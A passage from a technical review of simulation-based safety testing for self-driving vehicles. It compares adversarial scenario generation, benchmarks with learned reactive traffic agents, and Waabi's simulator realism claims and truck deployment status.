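To find a more dangerous version of the cut-in, MixSim picks one agent and searches for the route that brings the tested vehicle closest to a collision. Every attempt is a full closed-loop simulation in which the vehicle drives itself and the other agents react. The search method, Bayesian optimization, uses the results so far to estimate which untried route is most promising. It needs no knowledge of how the driving system works inside. (As printed, the formula maximizes the distance to a collision, which would make the scene safer, so Suo and colleagues presumably maximized its negative.)

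The comparison was with the approach in *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), from Urtasun's group at Uber ATG. *AdvSim* searched directly over an agent's acceleration and the curvature of its path at each moment. It also changed the lidar data to match the new movements, so it could test perception along with planning. The test was open loop, however. The driving system received one second of lidar data and planned the next five seconds, and the other cars did not respond to the plan.

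AdvSim's search raised the collision rates of four driving systems from 8.5–20.4 percent to 25.2–42.2 percent. The altered car had to stay clear of the path the tested vehicle's human driver had taken, so the system always had at least one way to avoid colliding with it. The dangers the search found were partly specific to the system under test. Scenes built against one system, PLT, caused collisions in 31.6 percent of cases when PLT was driving, but in only 13.1 percent when another system, P3, was driving. A tester who wants the worst case for a new version of a driving system therefore has to run the search again.

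Suo and colleagues tested both kinds of search on 400 highway agents, with up to 75 attempts per agent. Searching over free trajectories, as in AdvSim, caused a collision in 43.7 percent of cases, compared with 26.5 percent for searching over routes. Rejecting trajectories that left the road or hit other cars made the free search faster, but its success rate stayed at 43.7 percent and the driving it produced was no more realistic.

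MixSim measured realism with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence for acceleration was 0.57 with free trajectories and 0.31 with routes, and for sideways acceleration it was 0.83 and 0.53. The route search found fewer crashes, but the drivers in them behaved more like the reference traffic.

The lower success rate may not be a weakness, because tuning a vehicle to survive drivers that no one meets on the road may make it worse in ordinary traffic. But a route contains no speeds, so the search cannot directly make the car ahead brake hard, as real drivers do. Some of the crashes it missed may have been realistic, and the experiment does not show how many. MixSim's dangerous drivers were also still unusual. Their divergence for acceleration was about three times as high as in ordinary highway simulations,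 where it was 0.10.

### Near misses with adjustable difficulty

Two papers that Urtasun co-wrote for ICRA 2026, a robotics conference, go beyond routes. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn ordinary scenes into near misses. They argue that searches for collisions produce drivers who behave unnaturally and neglect near misses, which also test a driving system.

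Their model, Flow-VAE, gives each agent a latent variable, as TrafficSim does, and learns from both ordinary and dangerous scenes. A second network then learns to shift the latent variables from values typical of ordinary driving, Z₀, to values typical of dangerous driving, Z₁. In training, it receives a point on the straight line between them,

Z(t) = (1 − t) · Z₀ + t · Z₁

and learns to output the direction Z₁ − Z₀. In simulation, the network moves the latent variables along in small steps. Stopping halfway gives a milder scene, so a tester could make a cut-in gradually more severe. A separate label also sets the difficulty. Going from its lowest to its highest setting reduced the median shortest time to collision from 3.26 to 1.97 s.

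The researchers found only about 500 suitable dangerous scenes in real driving logs. They added roughly 10,000 simulated ones, in which a scripted car cut in or braked hard among learned traffic. In one experiment, training on a mix with 40 or 60 percent real scenes produced near misses in 58.3 percent of cases, compared with 35.4 percent for training on real scenes alone and 39.5 percent for training on simulated scenes alone.

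In the main comparison, Flow-VAE produced near misses in 45.8 percent of scenes and collisions for 1.6 percent of agents. The figures for STRIVE, which searches the latent variables for collisions, were 30.2 and 7.0 percent. The test set had only about 100 scenes, a fifth of the real dangerous ones, so the difference in near misses is roughly 15 scenes. Flow-VAE was closer to real driving in speed and acceleration, but STRIVE was closer in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

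Flow-VAE selects both the dangerous driver and the maneuver, which saves design work but prevents testers from requesting a specific maneuver, such as a cut-in. Gong and colleagues suggest adding that control as a next step. Their model also appears to have driven the threatened vehicle in these tests, so the near-miss rate could change when a separate driving system controls that vehicle.

### Setting the gap in words

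In the second paper, *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tester describes the event in ordinary language, and GPT-5, a large language model, translates the description into mathematical conditions. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying such conditions, then calculates the agent's starting position, speeds and accelerations. It recalculates them during the simulation as the tested vehicle moves.

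For the cut-in, a condition could require the other car to be 15 m ahead of the tested vehicle after five seconds. If both start level at 25 m/s and the tested vehicle holds its speed, the other car has to accelerate at 1.2 m/s², because ½ · 1.2 · 5² = 15. If the tested vehicle instead starts accelerating at 1 m/s² after two seconds, the original plan would put the other car only 10.5 m ahead. Recalculating the plan at that point raises the other car's acceleration to 2.2 m/s² and restores the 15 m gap. A MixSim route could not guarantee that gap.

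Rong and colleagues compared plans fixed in advance with plans recalculated during the simulation, using four types of intersection scenario. Recalculating raised the success rate by 23 percent overall. Most of the benefit came from the two types in which the event depended on the tested vehicle's position.

They also tested the full method on 60 written descriptions of intersection scenarios, where it succeeded more often than ProSim, a learned traffic model. ProSim received target positions from the solver's plans but often failed to reach them at the right time, for example because it accelerated too slowly. The result therefore reflects differences in precise timing more than differences in language understanding.

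The method gains this precision by keeping its agents on a calculated path. They cannot move sideways from it, so they have less freedom than MixSim's routes allow. Rong and colleagues ran their experiments on one map with one specially controlled agent. They checked that the agent's movements were physically possible but did not measure whether it drove like a human.

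## Whether reactive simulated traffic makes safety tests valid

Replacing replayed or rule-based cars with learned, reactive agents can change a driving system's test results without making them more accurate. In benchmarks published since 2025, the results changed, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of the systems tested. Showing that the new results are more accurate is harder because it requires a comparison with real driving. Waabi has published such a comparison for its simulator as a whole.

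### Planner scores among learned agents

*nuPlan-R* keeps the scenes of the nuPlan benchmark but replaces its IDM agents with learned ones. A diffusion model generates their driving by refining random noise step by step into plausible movements. Each agent's state at each moment has its own noise level. When the tested vehicle moves, the simulator inserts the vehicle's new state with little noise, and the model adjusts the other agents' still noisy futures to fit it.

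Only some agents react. The benchmark chooses them with a score:

I = w₁ · exp(−d/d₀) + w₂ · |v|/v_max + w₃ · (1 − |cos θ|)

Here d is the agent's distance from the tested vehicle, v its relative velocity, v_max the largest relative velocity in the scene and θ the difference in heading. The other symbols are constants. The agents with the highest scores react, and the rest replay their recorded motion. This saves computation and keeps most of the traffic close to the recording, but it can miss an important car, such as one following the tested vehicle at the same speed. That car scores zero on the second and third terms, so in dense traffic it might only replay its recorded motion and be unable to brake in response to the tested vehicle.

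In randomly chosen scenes, the new agents changed planners' scores by up to 6.1 points out of 100 but left the order of the eight planners unchanged. In scenes selected for difficulty, the order changed:

| Planner | Type | Score among IDM agents | Score among learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned corrections | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
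| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.8 | 46.1 |

PDM-Hybrid fell from first place to third, while PlanTF rose from fifth to second. The simulated traffic would therefore change which planner a developer picks for difficult scenes.

*nuPlan-R* attributes this to the simplicity of the old agents, which had helped rule-based planners. PDM-Closed uses IDM to generate candidate paths, so the old traffic followed the same kind of rules as the planner. But a similar match may now favor the learned planners. Diffusion-Planner and the new agents are both diffusion models with the same type of network, and replaying most of the traffic helps any planner that stays close to the recorded drive. Not every learned planner gained, since RasterModel scored lower.

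Some evidence suggests that the new traffic is more realistic. Its times to collision had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.015 from those in the recordings, compared with 0.062 for IDM. The recorded human drive also scored higher among learned agents in the difficult scenes, at 85.9 against 68.8. However, learned agents differed little from replayed ones on one important measure, the rate of collisions involving the tested vehicle. With Diffusion-Planner driving, that rate was 1.45 percent among learned agents, 1.53 percent among replayed ones and 2.33 percent among IDM agents. The study has no road results for the planners, so it cannot show which ranking is right.

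### Agents facing a vehicle they do not control

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which entrants simulate each recorded scene 32 times. The score measures how probable the recorded speeds, distances, collisions and other features are, given those in the simulations. A high score does not necessarily mean that the simulated agents react well, because the entrants' software also drives the vehicle that would be under test, so the agents never encounter an independent driving system.

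The rules do require a separate policy for that vehicle, so entrants cannot plan its next move jointly with the agents' moves. But a policy trained on the same recordings will mostly behave as the agents' model predicts. Montali and colleagues themselves suggested testing agents against vehicle policies that entrants do not control. The realism score can also fall when simulated traffic becomes safer. In an experiment in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, rules that steered a model away from unsafe moves cut its collision rate from 4.70 to 4.20 percent but lowered its score from 0.7647 to 0.7611.

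*ReactSim-Bench*, by Zhang and colleagues, takes control of the tested vehicle away from the traffic model. The researchers used a planner to generate alternative drives for recorded nuPlan scenes. They kept the drives that would conflict with replayed traffic, but only if other drivers could reasonably avoid the conflict, and checked them by hand. This produced 2,636 scenarios in which the vehicle turns a different way, shifts sideways, or changes its speed. The table shows how many agents per 100 scenarios collided with the vehicle and were at fault.

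| Traffic model | Model also drives the vehicle | Vehicle follows the altered drive | Average distance from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 98.3 | – |
| CTG | 25.3 | 62.0 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 8.2 | 22.8 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 7.8 | 14.6 | 2.55 m |
| SMART | 1.3 | 14.2 | 0.80 m |
| CATK | 1.0 | 14.3 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 1.0 | 14.1 | 0.83 m |

Every learned model avoided many of the collisions that replay caused, and the best avoided about 86 percent of them. But the three models closest to the recordings had 11 to 15 times as many collisions as they did when they also drove the vehicle. Part of that increase comes from the altered drives, which the researchers selected to be difficult, so not all of it comes from the models no longer driving the vehicle.

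How closely a model matched the recordings also did not reliably predict how well it reacted to the altered vehicle. MTR matched them less closely than CTG but had less than a quarter as many collisions with that vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also cite CATK and SMART, where CATK was more realistic but reacted slightly worse. However, the two models differed by only about two collisions in 2,636 scenarios, which is too few to support a conclusion.

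In one scenario, the tested vehicle enters a highway from a ramp earlier than in the recording, so the car behind has to yield. Under CTG, that car stays close to its recorded path and hits the tested vehicle. Under CATK, it brakes, but not enough, and under TrajTok, it slows down in time.

The benchmark measures whether agents react safely, but not whether they react as people do. SMART's agents exceeded an acceleration or braking limit of 6 m/s² in 9.7 percent of time steps, compared with 0.2 percent for the recorded drivers. If some of those steps came during emergency braking, SMART avoided crashes that a human driver might not have. Replanning more than once a second generally improved reactions because the agents could respond sooner to the vehicle's actions. This supports the concern that TrafficSim's slower replanning could matter more in a safety test than its average errors suggested.

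In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) used two planners that respond to the traffic, instead of a fixed drive, to test reactions. Their model learns from lidar data as well as recorded paths, because the recorded positions of cars don't include the obstruction that makes a driver slow at a blind corner. The model first predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, then uses that prediction to generate the agents' movements.

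When a rule-based planner drove the vehicle, the collision rate between the vehicle and simulated agents was 10.48 percent under AutoWorld and 34.51 percent under Nexus, a rival diffusion model. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.05 and 38.29 percent. AutoWorld's agents therefore responded much better to an independent driver, but the planner may have caused some of the collisions.

*nuPlan-R*, whose agents use the Nexus design, reports a collision rate of only 1.75 percent for Nexus. The two studies used different planners and test scenes and may count collisions differently, so a tester cannot treat either figure as the simulator's general error rate. A collision rate above 10 percent would still make it hard to find a driving system's own rare failures among those of the simulated traffic.

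### Comparing a simulated drive with the real one

Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, proposed a direct test of whether a simulator predicts what happens on the road. Waabi records a real drive and builds a digital twin of it, including the other road users, the weather and the road surface. The twin supplies the start of the simulation. The same version of the driving software then drives in closed loop among reactive agents. Finally, Waabi compares the truck's simulated path with its real one:

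realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7 percent. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, a syndicated MIT Technology Review article, describes tests of about 20 seconds each, run on many thousands of recorded snippets. Urtasun explained the score in the article using the example of a truck traveling at 30 m/s. The simulator predicts the truck's position to within 10 cm for every 30 m it travels, an error of about 0.33 percent, which matches the reported score.

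The test covers the whole simulator, so errors in the sensor data, the computer's response time, the truck's physics or the other drivers' behavior can all change the truck's path. A high score is evidence that these parts work together, but it doesn't show how accurate any one of them is. Errors can also cancel out, for example if the simulated truck detects a car late but that car cuts in more gently than the real one did.

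If the error grows in proportion to distance, a truck at 30 m/s is 2 m off after 20 seconds. Two meters ahead or behind rarely matters on an open highway, but 2 m to the side would take the truck out of its lane. When a truck stops behind a queue after 300 m, an error of 0.3 percent is 0.9 m, which could be the difference between stopping in time and hitting the last car. The score does not distinguish between these cases.

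On an empty, straight road, a very simple simulator would also score about 99.7 percent if it got the truck's speed right to within 0.1 m/s. Scores for log replay or IDM agents on the same drives would help, but Urtasun's post doesn't include them. It also doesn't give the spread of scores. An average of 99.7 percent could mean that every test had an error of 0.3 percent, or that 99 tests in 100 were perfect and one was wrong by 30 percent.

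The post shows five examples, all ordinary highway maneuvers: making room for a vehicle on the shoulder, taking an exit, letting traffic merge, passing a slow truck and changing lanes for merging traffic. Their scores run from 99.0 to 99.8 percent and average 99.4. Passing the slow truck scored lowest, with an error about three times the overall average. Five examples are too few to show a pattern, but easy driving could be raising the overall average score.

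Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, called 99.7 percent "a strong result" but told the magazine that without technical details "its significance is unclear". His objection is fair, even though Wayve competes with Waabi.

A more basic limit is that the test provides little evidence of how reactive agents would respond if the truck behaved differently than it did in the recording. The real and simulated trucks run the same software in the same situation, so they should behave almost identically. The other drivers then only need to repeat their recorded behavior, which replayed agents would do perfectly. A high score can show that making the agents reactive did not spoil the reconstruction.

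### Scenes that have no real counterpart

Urtasun argues for simulation because dangerous events are rare. By her figures, people drive about 100 million miles for each fatal accident, a distance that would take 1,000 trucks a year to cover. This rarity also limits the paired test, because Waabi can pair a simulation only with something that has happened to one of its trucks. Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that matching behavior across "many, many, many situations that reflect reality" would prove that simulation and reality do not differ. Applying that result to a near-crash that no Waabi truck has been in would still require assuming that the simulated drivers behave realistically in emergencies.

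Urtasun considers the usual alternative, comparing distributions, insufficient for validation. A truck might brake hard as often in simulation as on the road, but for different reasons. In simulation it might mistake something for a pedestrian, while on the road it might misjudge a piece of tire. The distributions would match, but the simulator would lead engineers to the wrong fault.

Her own group's MixSim relied on such a comparison, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to evaluate its what-if scenes, which have no recorded outcome. The two positions are compatible if comparing distributions serves only to detect unrealistic behavior. A large divergence can reveal that simulated cars accelerate in ways real cars do not, but a small one does not show that each simulated driver reacted correctly.

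Even a large divergence from ordinary traffic is hard to interpret in an emergency. People brake harder than usual when a truck suddenly stops in front of them, so an accurate model would diverge too. It should be compared with human drivers in similar emergencies, but there are few recordings of these. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, list the validity of simulations under interventions such as a sudden stop among the requirements that earlier surveys had not fully addressed.

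### A real truck among virtual cars

In July 2025, Waabi described Mixed Reality Testing, a method for staging dangerous scenes with a real truck and virtual road users. The driving system controls the truck on a closed track while a simulator on the truck's computer adds the virtual road users to the camera and lidar data within milliseconds. When the truck brakes or steers, the simulator accounts for its new position and the virtual road users respond. Urtasun compared it to "putting goggles on a self-driving vehicle", as quoted in FreightWaves' *Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety*.

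Conventional track tests use dummies and carefully timed props, which are expensive to set up and hard to repeat exactly. With virtual road users, Waabi can run one test after another without resetting the track and simulate a drunk driver approaching head-on. It can also check how well the truck limits damage when a crash is unavoidable.

The method removes the need to simulate the truck's brakes, tires and computer delays. If a virtual car cuts in and the truck has to brake, the stopping distance is real, and Waabi could compare it with the distance its full simulator predicts for the same scene. That would extend paired testing to some emergencies.

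But a behavior model still controls the virtual drivers. If the truck brakes in front of a virtual car, the model determines how quickly that car slows down. Because that car is simulated both on the track and in the simulator, agreement between the two would not show that a person would have braked the same way.

### Waabi's trucks in late 2026

In March 2025, Waabi planned to remove people from its trucks by the end of that year and to use its simulator as part of the safety evidence for regulators. It missed that deadline. In October 2026, Volvo trucks running Waabi's driving system began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston for Warp, a freight network, with an observer in the driver's seat (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas*, 2026).

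The trucks delivering cement to a data center site in West Texas probably still carry observers. Cole's December report on the deliveries for the news site BetaKit (2026) does not mention whether anyone is on board, but *AI卡车为AI数据中心运水泥 开启智能自建循环* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from CFi.CN, reports that Waabi plans to operate without drivers in 2027.

The observers' presence does not show that the simulator is inaccurate. Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said in September that the driving system was ready and that the company was waiting for Volvo to finish validating the truck, according to Riehl (2026), in *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*. Removing the observers would show that the companies accept the safety evidence, but not that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

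The road results published so far are also too limited to check the simulator. MATR's *This Canadian Robotrucker Says Its AI Now Drives Highways Without Advance Training* (2026) describes a 300-mile run without interventions on a route the system had not practiced in simulation. This is evidence that the driving system can handle unfamiliar roads. But a system that needed an intervention every 100 miles on average would still complete such a run without one about 5 percent of the time. Urtasun puts life-threatening accidents at roughly one per 10 million miles of human driving, so a single run provides almost no evidence about the risk of such accidents. The freight trips could provide better evidence if Waabi published its simulator's predictions of how other drivers respond when its trucks brake or merge, along with how those drivers actually responded.
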